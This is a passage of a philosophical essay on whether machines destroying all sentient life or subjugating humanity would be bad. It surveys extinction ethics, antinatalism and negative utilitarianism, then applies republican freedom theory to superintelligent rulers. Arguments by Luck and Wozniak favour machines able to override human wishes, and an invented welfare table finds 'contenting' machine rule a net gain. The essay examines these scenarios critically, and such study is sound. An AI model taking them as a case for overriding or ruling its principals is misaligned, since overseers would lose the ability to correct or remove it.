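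Fanciullo concludes that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. His challenge is serious, but values conflict in other cases too. A city may have to choose between preserving a medieval cathedral and building a hospital, and few people think the difficulty of weighing them shows that cathedrals have no value of their own. Counting only welfare avoids the conflict, but if that means adding up totals, it brings back the repugnant conclusion. Someone who finds that conclusion harder to accept than an imprecise trade-off can reasonably continue to hold that humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of future lives.

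In 1978 Jonathan Bennett suggested that humanity has business to finish, and that it would be a shame to stop in the middle. People who agree with him mention a complete theory of the universe or a lasting peace. His view helps explain why we would probably be sorrier to lose humanity a week before it understood the origin of life than a week after. But it also suggests that nothing would be lost if we died out after finishing all our business. Some of that business can't be finished, since peace lasts only as long as there are people who keep it.

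Hans Jonas based his account on responsibility. As far as we know, humans are the only creatures that can take moral responsibility for what they do. Jonas called us the foothold of a moral universe in the physical one, and concluded that we must do nothing that would destroy the future possibility of such life. One advantage of his view is that it doesn't depend on whether future people would be happy. But it is hard to see why there must always be somebody with duties. If a club dissolves, its members no longer have to attend meetings, and it would be strange to complain that nobody is now fulfilling the obligation. Jonas also needs to claim that responsible beings are valuable in themselves, which is close to what Frick says about humanity.

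Frick and Jonas may disagree about when the loss occurs. Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what we take humanity to be depends on what we value about humans. Humanity might continue in descendants with unfamiliar bodies if we value the capacity for responsibility, but it might end while our descendants were thriving if we value a recognisably human way of life.

### If the animals go too

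Chalmers writes of destroying all sentient life, but nearly everything philosophers have written about this loss concerns human extinction. Mogensen sets aside the end of all sentient life, except where we should expect it to accompany the end of humanity. He points out that humans could easily die out while other sentient life survived. For example, an engineered pandemic that killed every human would be unlikely to wipe out distantly related animals.

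The total view counts future animals in the same way as future people. If the wild bird population stayed at about 50 billion for Sagan's 10 million years and each bird lived for two years, there would be 250 quadrillion birds, or 500 for every future human. On this view, their absence would be a loss if a typical bird's life contains more pleasure than suffering, but nobody knows whether it does. A person-affecting view doesn't count the absence of future birds or future people as a loss.

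Final value extends easily to animals. Many people would be sorry if the last tigers died peacefully in their sleep, and not because of the happiness future tigers would have had. Scheffler's idea about valuing extends only indirectly, because animals don't value things in his sense, though people value animals and want them to continue. Bennett's and Jonas's arguments don't extend to animals, because animals have no unfinished business and bear no moral responsibility that could disappear with them.

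Killing the animals could still make the human loss worse. If only humans died out, another species might eventually develop science, art and morality. Mogensen mentions that a successor species might gain technological mastery, although he doubts that its values would inspire much confidence. If every sentient creature died, evolution would have to start again from much further back, with plants and microbes. It might still produce such a species, because animals appeared only about 600 million years ago and the Earth may have a billion years left.

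### If we are doomed anyway

Humanity will eventually end whatever anyone does. Mark Johnston, discussing Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in Boston Review, describes a future universe so thinly spread that nothing recognisably human could exist in it. He thinks what matters is how well humanity lives until then. If so, machines that destroyed us would take only the time between an early end and a late one, which is still 10 million years on Sagan's assumptions.

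Mogensen discusses an argument that would make this difference almost nothing. If some cause makes humanity extinct on a certain date, then had it not done so that day, it would probably have done so shortly afterwards, so we lose very little by going extinct on that particular date. He compares this with a puzzle about a young woman who absent-mindedly steps in front of a bus and is killed. Had the bus not killed her that day, it might have injured her so badly that she died a few weeks later, yet nobody concludes that she lost only a few weeks of life. Similarly, if machines destroy us, we want to know how that compares with their never doing so, not with their doing so a day later.

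In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, a commentary on Chalmers's paper, Jesse Prinz (2013) argues that if Chalmers is right to expect an intelligence explosion, one has probably happened already. Superintelligent beings would create many more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. Prinz suggests that our creators would destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replies that such beings would probably run millions of universes at once and leave them unattended, and would have little to fear from worlds they weren't observing. He compares them to a scientist who leaves a program running overnight and collects the statistics in the morning.

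Prinz also asks whether we should care about our doom. Being unable to prevent it would be no reason to stop thinking it bad. If our creators switched us off, everyone we know of, human and animal, would die, and this would be as bad for them as any other painless death. But other sentient life would survive, because the creators and their other simulations would remain. Jonas's moral universe might also survive, if the creators could take responsibility for what they had done. For a total utilitarian, the loss would depend on what the creators did next with the computer. If they ran another world with just as many happy people, total happiness would be no lower.

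## The case that a world without sentient life would be better

Some philosophers believe it would be better if there were no sentient life. Mogensen quotes David Benatar, who wrote in 2006 that it would be better if there were no more people, "and indeed no more conscious life". Torres uses the term "pro-extinctionism" for the view that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist. On the graph of badness against deaths, a pro-extinctionist's line could rise until the last death, as other people's lines do, and then drop. The drop represents all the future suffering prevented by extinction. If the drop is larger than the rise before it, the catastrophe makes things better overall on this view.

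### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence is always a harm. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a daughter, Zoe. He would compare the possibilities like this:

| | Zoe exists | Zoe never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Her pain is bad | The absence of her pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it |
| Pleasure | Her pleasure is good | The absence of her pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses out |

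In the row for pain, it is better if Zoe never exists. In the row for pleasure, Benatar thinks existence has no real advantage, though most of us would say it does. Her pleasures would be good for her, he argues, but she isn't deprived of them if she never exists. Never existing therefore has an advantage and no drawback. The argument requires only that Zoe's life would contain some pain, and Benatar accepts that even a life of bliss with a single pinprick would be slightly worse than no life. The same reasoning applies to a calf or a machine that can feel. If every new sentient life harms whoever lives it, a world where no more such lives begin is better.

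To show how something good can fail to be an advantage, Benatar imagines Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill but can't recover quickly. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it. The parallel with pleasure isn't close, because quick recovery is useful only to people who get ill, whereas pleasure seems worth having for its own sake.

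Benatar's stronger argument is that his table explains what most people already believe. We think couples have a duty not to create a child who would live in agony, but no duty to create a happy one. People can regret, for the child's sake, having had a child who suffers, but they can't regret, for a child's sake, never having had a happy one. We are sad to hear of people suffering on a distant island, but if the island is uninhabited, we don't grieve for the happy islanders who might have lived there.

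We can explain these beliefs in other ways. A miserable child can complain about having been created, whereas nobody can complain that a couple didn't create a happy child. That difference explains the duties and the regret, and there is nobody on the empty island to feel sorry for. This account doesn't imply that an ordinary happy child is worse off for having been born. But like Narveson's view, it may imply that it would be better for humanity to die out than for a few future people to have miserable lives.

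Elizabeth Harman objects that Benatar uses "good" and "bad" in two senses. The absence of Zoe's pain can't be good *for* Zoe, who doesn't exist, so it must be good simpliciter. But in that sense, the absence of her pleasure might well be bad. It clearly isn't bad for anyone, but the absence of her pain isn't good for anyone either. Benatar answers that he judges the absence of pain by the interests Zoe would have had. By those interests, though, missing a wonderful life seems a pity too. Harman's objection seems right, and it leaves Benatar relying on the common beliefs, which can be explained in ways other than his table.

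### Whether most lives are worth living

Benatar also argues that our lives are much worse than we think. People remember good things more readily than bad ones, are too optimistic about the future, and stop counting misfortunes once they get used to them. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, which hides the troubles everyone shares. He thinks evolution would favour such illusions, since people who saw their lives accurately might have fewer children.

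Todd May replies in his book *Should We Go Extinct?* that life is better than Benatar thinks, according to Daily Philosophy's review of the book, *Better for Us if You Leave Now*. May grants that many people, such as those living in slavery or war, have terrible lives. Some evidence supports him. The Irish Times' *Ideas in philosophy on human extinction are toxic seeds* cites cross-cultural research as showing that suffering does not dominate people's lives. Ed and Carol Diener reviewed research of this kind in 1996 and found that most people report being happier than neutral, with the possible exception of people in very poor societies. Measures that don't depend on self-reports also supported this finding.

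Benatar would say that the biases inflate many of these answers. They probably do, but showing that people overrate their lives doesn't show that those lives are bad. For that, the biases must be large enough to make bad lives seem good. Adaptation may not even be a bias. If a woman who loses the use of her legs is in despair for a year and then enjoys her life again, she may be right about how she now feels. So the evidence favours May for most humans, although it doesn't cover animals or people who haven't been born yet.

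### If only suffering counts

Surveys of happiness would not persuade negative utilitarians, because on the classical version of their view, happiness counts for nothing and one outcome is better than another if it contains less suffering. The idea comes from Karl Popper, who proposed replacing "the greatest happiness" with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". It has some appeal, because a stranger in agony seems to have a claim on our help that a contented stranger who could be happier does not. But it also implies that no world could be better than one without sentient life, since such a world would contain no suffering.

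R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), turned this into an objection. He imagined a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so a negative utilitarian would have to say that the ruler had a duty to kill them. Smart thought we would surely call this wicked. He added that, by the same reasoning, any painless murder would benefit the victim. He conceded that Popper also had principles against intolerance and tyranny, which such a ruler might violate, but thought that anybody who took negative utilitarianism seriously would override those principles.

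Smart's objection is mainly about an act. Someone could agree that the ruler would be wicked and still think an empty world would be better than ours, just as someone can refuse to murder one person to prevent two murders. Knutsson (2017) points out that traditional utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, have a similar problem. They would have to approve of killing everyone in a paradise without any suffering if slightly happier beings took their place. Knutsson concludes that they can't use objections like Smart's to favor their theory over his. That seems right, but most people aren't utilitarians of either kind and can reject both theories.

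One version of the objection concerns only which world is better, so replying that killing is wrong doesn't answer it. Classical negative utilitarians have to say that an empty world would be better than a paradise in which billions of people live long, joyful lives and once a year one of them stubs a toe.

Knutsson can accept this implication because he doesn't believe there is any positive well-being. He says he has never had an experience he would call above neutral, and that when he achieved something important, he mainly felt relief. In his view, a pleasant afternoon at a spa is an afternoon with less discomfort than usual. If he is right, paradise contains no positive well-being to outweigh the sore toe, so an empty world would be better.

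Many people would say that Knutsson is wrong about their own experiences. A child who laughs at a puppet show doesn't seem to be recovering from anything. Knutsson replies that we can choose how to label experiences, and that he and his critics disagree about how to categorise them. But if that is their only disagreement, the child's laughter is the same under either label. We still have to decide whether it makes a world better, and it is hard to believe that it doesn't.

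In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid Smart's objection. He counts frustrated needs instead of suffering, including the need not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. If reducing some individuals' frustration would increase other people's, his principle doesn't immediately settle the case, which needs a fuller ethical analysis. Painlessly killing people who want to live would presumably be such a case. The revision makes the theory more humane, but it does so by no longer treating suffering as the only thing that matters.

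### Suffering that nothing could outweigh

Someone can value happiness and still think that no amount of it could make up for the worst suffering. In a 2021 New Statesman essay, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp imagines an asteroid that would suddenly end all life on Earth, and asks whether this would be worse than life continuing. He borrows a test from the Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis, who proposed judging a future by imagining living through every experience in it, painful and pleasant. Crisp says he would not be eager to live through them all.

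Crisp then narrows the choice. You can cease to exist now, or have an hour of torture by electric shock followed by pleasure and other goods for as long as you like. People who haven't been through such torture may underestimate it. Jacobo Timerman, who was tortured in Argentina, concluded that the pain was impossible to convey. Even people who have been in agony may not remember it well. Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour, wrote during a remission that her pains had vanished so completely that she could not recall them. Crisp thinks it is not unreasonable to believe that no amount of good could ever counterbalance an hour of torture. If that is true, immediate extinction would be the best outcome, since the future will certainly contain such hours. He claims only that extinction might be good.

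Lewis's test isn't neutral, because it combines everybody's experiences into one enormously long life. Rawls objected to this step when he said that utilitarians ignore the difference between persons. Crisp's point about memory also applies in reverse, because someone in agony is badly placed to appreciate joy.

Another difficulty is that we accept small risks of agony for the sake of ordinary pleasures. Driving to the seaside slightly increases your chance of burning to death in a crash. Crisp's supporters might say we can ignore a risk of one in a hundred million. But if eight billion people each take a trip with that risk, about 80 of them will die in agony. If no amount of pleasure can outweigh one such death, it would be better if nobody went to the seaside. Most of us don't believe that, although we might if we had seen such a crash.

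Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that we can arrive at Crisp's idea from premises that seem much less extreme. One of them concerns lives that are barely not worth living. Mogensen's example, in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, is a person who spends their whole life in a stupor, feeling nothing except when they hear a slightly irritating buzzing noise. The argument is:

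1. Adding happy lives to the world makes it worse if enough buzzing lives come with them.
2. A single life of constant torture is worse than any number of buzzing lives.
3. So adding happy lives to the world makes it worse if even one life of constant torture comes with them, however many happy lives there are and however happy they are.

If X is the existing population, Y the happy lives, nB a large enough number of buzzing lives, T one tortured life, and > means "is better than", the reasoning is:

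X > X + Y + nB > X + Y + T

Most people would agree that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of buzzing lives. They may be less sure that even one tortured life is worse than any number of buzzing lives, but Mogensen derives this from the first claim. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a million buzzing lives. Then two would be no worse than two million, and ten billion would be no worse than ten quadrillion, which contradicts the first claim.

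The derivation assumes that we can always rank two populations, that rankings are transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that whether a change is an improvement doesn't depend on people it doesn't affect. Mogensen thinks we might give up the first assumption, but that this wouldn't help much. It would still follow that no amount of happiness can compensate for some fixed number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, and in a long enough future even that many might be a tiny fraction of everyone who lives.

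So anyone who rejects the conclusion probably has to give up one of the claims about buzzing lives. They could say, as the total view implies, that enough buzzing lives would be worse than ten billion tortured ones. If a buzzing life has a welfare of −1 and a tortured life −1,000,000, then more than ten quadrillion buzzing lives would be worse. But it's hard to believe that faint irritation, spread over enough people, is worse than billions of lifetimes of torture.

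Alternatively, they could say that some lives are so good that no number of buzzing lives could outweigh them. They could give each life two scores, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and one for trivial matters. We would compare the totals for deep matters first and use the trivial ones only to break ties. A buzzing life would score 0 on deep matters and −1 on trivial ones. If a very good life scores 3 on deep matters and a tortured life −5, two very good lives outweigh one tortured life, and no amount of buzzing can reverse that. This view implies that it would be worth creating trillions of people with slightly bad lives for the sake of one splendid life. That is unattractive, but it seems easier to accept than the claim that the buzzing could be worse than the torture.

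Another option, which Mogensen mentions, is to accept the conclusion but say that only suffering far worse than any life will ever contain is beyond compensation. But people find the view attractive because of real torture, like Timerman's, and this version doesn't rule out happiness outweighing such torture.

Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* may support Crisp less than it seems to. The people of Omelas live splendidly, but only because one child suffers horribly in a locked room. A few citizens find this intolerable and leave. Mogensen suggests that we sympathise with them because the city is *using* the child. He changes the story so that the child lives in a faraway country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the suffering, although rescuing the child would destroy the city. He doesn't have the same reaction to this version. In the interview, he concludes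 that extinction would probably still be very bad, but that the arguments should make us less certain of it.

### What humans do to animals

In the essay that Gulf News reprinted, May makes a case for human extinction that doesn't depend on any special theory about suffering. He argues that humans harm animals on an enormous scale by changing the climate, taking over their habitats and factory farming them. Human extinction would also end art and science, but May thinks that sacrificing even one innocent person to save Shakespeare's works would be too much. Unless animals matter vastly less than humans, he argues, art and science can't justify what we do to them.

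The Shakespeare example proves less than May thinks. We may refuse to sacrifice someone for *Hamlet* because killing them would be wrong, and that doesn't tell us whether a world with more art and more suffering is worse overall. In the essay, May also weighs only art and science against the harm to animals, leaving out the happiness of billions of people. His later book does count human happiness and, on Daily Philosophy's reading, concludes that the world might be better without us if we go on treating animals as we do now, but not if we change. Mogensen doesn't think it's obvious that we will go on this way, since people tolerated slavery for thousands of years before turning against it fairly quickly.

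Even if May is right, he has given us no reason to want the end of *all* sentient life. He argues that human extinction would be good because wild animals could then live without our interference, which requires that they survive. Machines that killed every animal would be doing to all of them what May blames us for doing to many. Farmed animals are an exception, since they would be better off if nobody bred them. Mogensen notes that an AI that wiped out humanity would probably be bad for the rest of the biosphere too, so people worried about wild animals have little reason to welcome it.

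The argument extends to all sentient life only if wild animals' lives are bad as well. A female cod may produce a million young. In a stable population, about two of them survive to replace their parents, and nearly all the rest die early. If the young can suffer, and their short lives are bad on balance, each survivor's life would have to be good enough to make up for about 500,000 others. Even the total view might then favour an empty world. Mogensen cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the writer Brian Tomasik as holding that suffering predominates in nature. Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that wild animals' lives are good on the whole, and suggest that the young of such species may be barely conscious when they die.

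It is hard to judge how good or bad life is even for animals we know well. Knutsson reports two experts' ratings of the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. For chickens raised for meat, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave 3 and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave −8. They agreed much more closely about hens in cages, at −8 and −7. Since experts can disagree by 11 points about farmed chickens, nobody should be confident about the average life of a herring. A lot also depends on whether many slightly bad lives can outweigh a few very good ones, as in the dispute about buzzing lives. Mogensen is willing to consider that they can't, but he warns us to be suspicious of a conclusion that suits humans so well.

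### Why most defenders would still condemn the killing

Benatar would be appalled by machines that killed everyone. He distinguishes killing-extinction, in which something cuts lives short, from dying-extinction, in which the last generation live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting, just as a film may not be worth going to see but not be bad enough to walk out of. In his view, people who already exist have an interest in going on, and death usually harms them. It deprives them of future goods and also annihilates them, which he thinks is bad in itself. So he would prefer humanity to die out without anyone being killed, although he accepts that the last generation might have a hard time.

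May similarly distinguishes people who never exist, and so have no lives to lose, from people who do exist, and whose lives could not be ended without great suffering. Mogensen says that if these arguments could justify any kind of human extinction, it would presumably be voluntary. Crisp's view of torture concerns only which outcomes are better, so it could be correct even if people had an absolute right not to be killed.

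Classical negative utilitarians can't appeal to such rights, since they think only the amount of suffering matters. But Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Mogensen for 80,000 Hours, explains that they generally don't favour working to cause human extinction, because they think it far more important to prevent futures in which someone deliberately creates suffering on a cosmic scale. This is a reason about priorities, and a critic could fairly say it doesn't explain what would be wrong with killing everyone painlessly.

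Someone can also prefer an empty world without thinking it would be *good*. If Knutsson is right that there is no positive well-being, the best possible total is zero, and an empty world would reach it without having anything good about it. Similarly, the best possible number of infections in a hospital is zero, but having none doesn't make anybody happy. Knutsson (2022) discusses the view that human extinction would be "less bad" than our continued existence, and distinguishes it from wanting humans to die out or being glad at the prospect, so a person who held that view could still mourn everybody who died.

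### What rejecting Chalmers's verdict requires

If Chalmers meant only that the killing would count against the outcome, hardly anyone except an Epicurean or a classical negative utilitarian needs to disagree with him. A reader can deplore torture and factory farming and still accept the stronger claim that destroying all sentient life would be bad overall. To reject that claim, the reader has to believe that the destruction would be no worse than what would otherwise have happened.

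To accept this case, a reader who counts happiness and suffering equally would need to believe that suffering will predominate for as long as sentient life lasts. That requires confident estimates of how fish feel and how our descendants will live, and nobody has good evidence for either. A reader who doesn't count happiness and suffering equally can be less confident about the facts but has to accept a stranger claim about value, for example that a blissful life with one pinprick in it is worse than no life, that an empty world is better than a paradise with a stubbed toe, or that no amount of happiness could make up for one hour of torture.

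The reader also has to weigh the suffering the destruction would prevent against the deaths it would cause. If harms to different individuals add up, even a small average harm to future people could outweigh the deaths, because there could be so many more of them than of us. A reader who rejects adding harms this way would need another reason to think that sparing people who don't yet exist matters more than avoiding the deaths. They would also have to deny that the survival of humanity, or of tigers, has enough value of its own to make the destruction worse overall.

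Doubting Chalmers's verdict requires much less than rejecting it. Someone who sees a one in ten chance that Crisp is right about torture can't be certain that the destruction would be bad, but can still think it very probably would be.

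## What would be bad about subjugation

What would be bad about machines subjugating humanity would depend heavily on how they treated us. They could be cruel, working people to exhaustion or tormenting them. They could neglect us, taking whatever land and energy they wanted and leaving us to live on the rest, as foxes live in a city. Or they could keep us content, with good food, medicine, company and entertainment.

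How bad each case is for the humans also depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think only pleasure and pain matter. Preference theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Others believe freedom, achievement or self-government makes a life better even for someone who doesn't enjoy or want it.

| | Hedonism | Preference satisfaction | Freedom, achievement and self-government as goods |
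|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel machines | Very bad | Very bad | Very bad |
| Neglectful machines | Depends how pleasant life is on what they leave us | Bad for anyone whose plans need what they took | Bad, though people may still run their own villages |
| Contenting machines | Not bad, and perhaps better than life now | Bad for anyone who wants a say, unless the machines have changed what people want | Bad in at least one respect |

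Every theory condemns cruelty, but it is less clear what would be bad about neglect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a colony whose imperial rulers mostly leave it alone. The colonists win independence, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did. Most of us would still say they had become freer. If so, people whom the machines ignored might lack something important even if they never met a machine. Their position would also be precarious, like that of a fox whose den is on land that somebody may want to build on.

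Theories of well-being disagree about whether subjugation would be bad for people who were content. A hedonist would have no objection if people enjoyed themselves as much as before. Many people find this hard to believe. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether we would plug into a machine that gave us any experiences we liked, and he expected us to refuse because we want to do things, not just feel as though we had done them. But contented subjects could still raise children, climb mountains and write novels. They might never cure a disease, because the machines would already have done it, but that loss would come from the machines' ability rather than their control, and would be the same if they obeyed us. Subjugation itself takes away freedom and self-government, so the case against contented subjugation depends mainly on those losses.

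### The slave of a kindly master

Roman writers thought that a slave with an indulgent master was still unfree, even if the master never gave an order. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a modern theory of freedom on this idea, which its supporters call republicanism, after the Roman republic. On his account, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in this sense when the people subject to it have no control over it.

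*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares Pettit's view of freedom with those of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. Hobbes held that a man is unfree only if something stops him doing what he wants to do. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. He thought that freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at will, since even if the doorkeeper is friendly, a person gets through only with his permission.

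Suppose a slave learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side, so that the master interferes with him less each year. If freedom just meant being left alone, the slave would be getting freer, but it seems more accurate to say that he is getting better at being a slave. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

Critics since William Paley in the eighteenth century have suspected that republicans are really objecting to risk. A kindly master may die, go bankrupt or lose his temper, so his slave is never safe. If risk is the only problem, slaves would lose nothing by having a master who was certain to remain kind. Pettit answers that we can make people safer either by improving the master's character or by reducing his power, but that only reducing his power makes them freer. This doesn't give the critic a reason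 to care about the difference, but an example may. A grown woman whose father had the legal power to annul her marriage could reasonably resent his having it, even if she were certain he would never use it, because whether she stays married should not be up to him.

Her resentment suggests that domination is bad in itself, not only because it is dangerous. But she might still be very happy, which suggests that domination isn't bad enough to ruin a life.

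### Whether a friendly machine would be our master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said of computers that had taken control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to explain why this would not be lucky at all. He is arguing with people who think that superintelligent machines would be fine as long as they were friendly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

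1. A superintelligent machine could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
2. So if it didn't harm us, that would be only because it didn't want to.
3. People who can act as they choose only while somebody more powerful allows it are not free.
4. So a friendly superintelligence would still make us unfree.

Sparrow thinks we would not be free even if the machine asked what we wanted and then did it. He writes that government is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". It has to justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and they have to be able to check its power if it doesn't, in the last resort by overthrowing it. The machine might listen to our objections, but we couldn't overthrow it.

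Sparrow admits that a machine that would certainly never want to harm us pushes republican intuitions "to their limits". He still says we would be unfree, because the machine could eat us if it wanted to. To leave us free, the machine would have to be *unable* to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine, or that something with such hardwired limits on its desires would count as an agent.

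It is hard to see why the difference between "never would" and "never could" should matter so much. Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God* that a decent person is incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet we still consider that person an agent. If a machine's kindness were equally fixed, "if it wanted to eat us, it could" would describe an impossible situation. Sparrow's argument is strong against a machine that merely happens to be kind at present. If the machine's kindness could not lapse, a better objection is that we would lose self-government even if we had nothing to fear, because we would no longer decide how to live together.

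Pettit also offers the eyeball test, by which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of a difference in power. Sparrow remarks that a superintelligence is unlikely to have eyeballs and that staring into its security cameras would not reassure us. He expects us to work at pleasing it, as dogs and cats work at pleasing us. The test concerns whether people have good reason to be afraid, so people who felt at ease with the machines could still fail it. Pettit says that even someone too defiant to defer may still be dominated.

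Sparrow calls the loss of freedom "disastrous", yet he allows that in some circumstances we should agree to become the machines' pets, presumably including those in which we would otherwise all die.

### Parents, delegates and the power to revoke

Not everyone dislikes Minsky's prediction. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak saying that we want to be "the family pet". Luck is more cautious, but he argues that Sparrow's argument proves too much. God, if there is one, could also interfere in our lives as he pleased. Even if he were good, we couldn't overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument ought to hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects many people to find this conclusion unappealing. Some will accept it cheerfully, and Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God.

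Luck's positive case starts from two imagined futures. In both, humans use a superintelligent machine to get rich, grow decadent and frightened, and decide to attack alien civilisations before they become a threat. In the first future, we destroy or dominate sentient life everywhere because the machine can't act against our wishes, while in the second it can and stops us. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, and concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free, not completely free. This means having as much freedom as we can while still letting a good agent intervene when that would be right.

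He finds support in family life. Young children can't remove their parents or veto their decisions. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that ending this domination altogether would deprive children of things that matter more to them, such as care and intimacy, so parents should dominate as little as they can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mistake in a similar argument. A relationship can be valuable as a whole without being valuable in every part. Laws that gave children rights reduced their parents' power over them, and this made childhood better. It would be foolish to remove that power entirely, but this doesn't show that the remaining power is good in itself. Luck's argument about the aliens makes the same mistake. He concludes that if rule by the right kind of machine were bad, our lost freedom would not be what made it bad. But his example shows only that losing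 some freedom can be worthwhile overall, and the loss can still be bad in itself.

Parents also differ from machines in that they are supposed to raise children who eventually no longer need them. A parent who planned to keep a healthy daughter dependent at 40 would be failing her, even if she were comfortable. The comparison with parenting could justify permanent subjugation only if humans never grew up by the machines' standards, which Luck doesn't claim.

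Delegation is a better model for legitimate power. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it on less than 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her. A government might similarly let a central bank set interest rates. Humanity could also put machines in charge of the power grid, or even the police, without becoming the machines' subjects.

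The arrangement works only if Andrea can get the key back. If Bob moves to another country with it, she is at his mercy, even though she gave it to him willingly. So a referendum that put machines in charge forever would not leave us free. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, since he gives up all his future liberty. The referendum would also bind people who weren't born when it was held. Consent might mean that the machines did us no wrong in taking power, but it would not show that living under them was good for us.

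Suppose the machines promise to step down whenever a majority asks. If they would keep the promise only because they are kind, a republican will say that we still depend on their goodwill. A slave whose master promises to free him on request is in a much better position than most slaves, but he can't enforce the promise. To meet the objection, we would need some way to make the machines step down, such as a switch they can't disable. But if we could remove them, they would not have subjugated us.

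Republicans disagree about what stops power from being arbitrary. Some think it is enough that effective, publicly known rules reliably constrain it. Others think the people affected must control it themselves. A machine bound by published rules that it could not change might satisfy the first group, even if humans had no vote. Its subjects would know the rules but have no way to improve a bad one.

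### Learning to like it

If machines ruled us, surveys showing that nearly everyone was satisfied might not settle whether anything was wrong. Jon Elster explains why in *Sour grapes* (1982). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who cares about satisfying wants would say that the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them would be an odd justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls wants like this adaptive preferences.

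The economist Amartya Sen objects to measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desires for a related reason. A person who is hungry, ill and homeless may score well on both if they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a LibreTexts chapter by Ingrid Robeyns, gives some evidence that circumstances affect people's choices in this way. Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education chose to do so.

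The same chapter warns against assuming too readily that people have adapted. The development researcher David Clark thought the evidence for adaptation was limited and hard to interpret. An outsider may think a poor woman has given up hope of a job when she has sensibly chosen something else she values over a job. Outsiders could make the same mistake about people living under machines.

Adapting to circumstances is often wise. Stoics and Epicureans advised people to want less. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, contrasts their case with Elster's and Sen's. Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that philosophers are wrong to focus on adaptation itself.

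Serene Khader's definition avoids this problem by requiring more than adaptation. For her, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and we don't think they would have formed it in good conditions. This explains what is wrong in the case of Sen's hungry man, since everybody agrees that food is part of basic flourishing. But the machines' contented subjects have plenty to eat. We can say that they have adapted to a bad situation only if freedom or self-government is also part of basic flourishing, which the hedonist denies. So adaptive preferences show only that the subjects' satisfaction is weak evidence that they are well off, not that they are badly off.

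How weak this evidence is depends on where the satisfaction came from. People might have compared machine rule with human government and preferred it. They might have stopped wanting independence once it was hopeless, like Elster's fox. They might have been born under the machines and never considered anything else. Or the machines might have altered their brains, which differs from Elster's case because nobody interfered with the fox. The obvious way to tell these cases apart would be to offer people independence and see whether they took it. If people chose to stay when the machines would have respected a refusal to be ruled, their choice would be strong evidence. But this test is impossible under real subjugation because people cannot leave.

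Preference theorists also have to decide whether people's old wishes still count after machines have changed what they want. If only present wishes matter, the more thoroughly a ruler can reshape people's wishes, the less harm it does by ruling them. That seems as bad a result as Berlin's happily free prisoner. A preference theorist can avoid it by counting the wishes people had before, or those they would have if they understood how their wishes had been changed. Neither answer helps much with people who are born under the machines' rule and content with it, because they never had other wishes.

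### Why Chalmers hedged

Chalmers may call subjugation "at least subjectively bad" because, unlike the destruction of all sentient life, it could benefit someone, namely the machines. If machines can have good and bad lives, which is a separate question, an impartial judge has to count what happens to them too.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the gains and losses might compare. Suppose that each of 8 billion free humans has a welfare of 50, on a scale where a life below 0 is worse than nothing. This falls to −50 under cruel machines, to 20 under neglectful ones, and to 40 under machines that keep us content, because losing our freedom takes away 10 points. Suppose also that there are 20 billion machines and that ruling us raises the welfare of each by 5, for a total gain of 100 billion.

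| | Loss per human | Total human loss | Neutral total | Machines needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 100 | 800 billion | −700 billion | 160 billion |
| Neglectful | 30 | 240 billion | −140 billion | 48 billion |
| Contenting | 10 | 80 billion | +20 billion | 16 billion |

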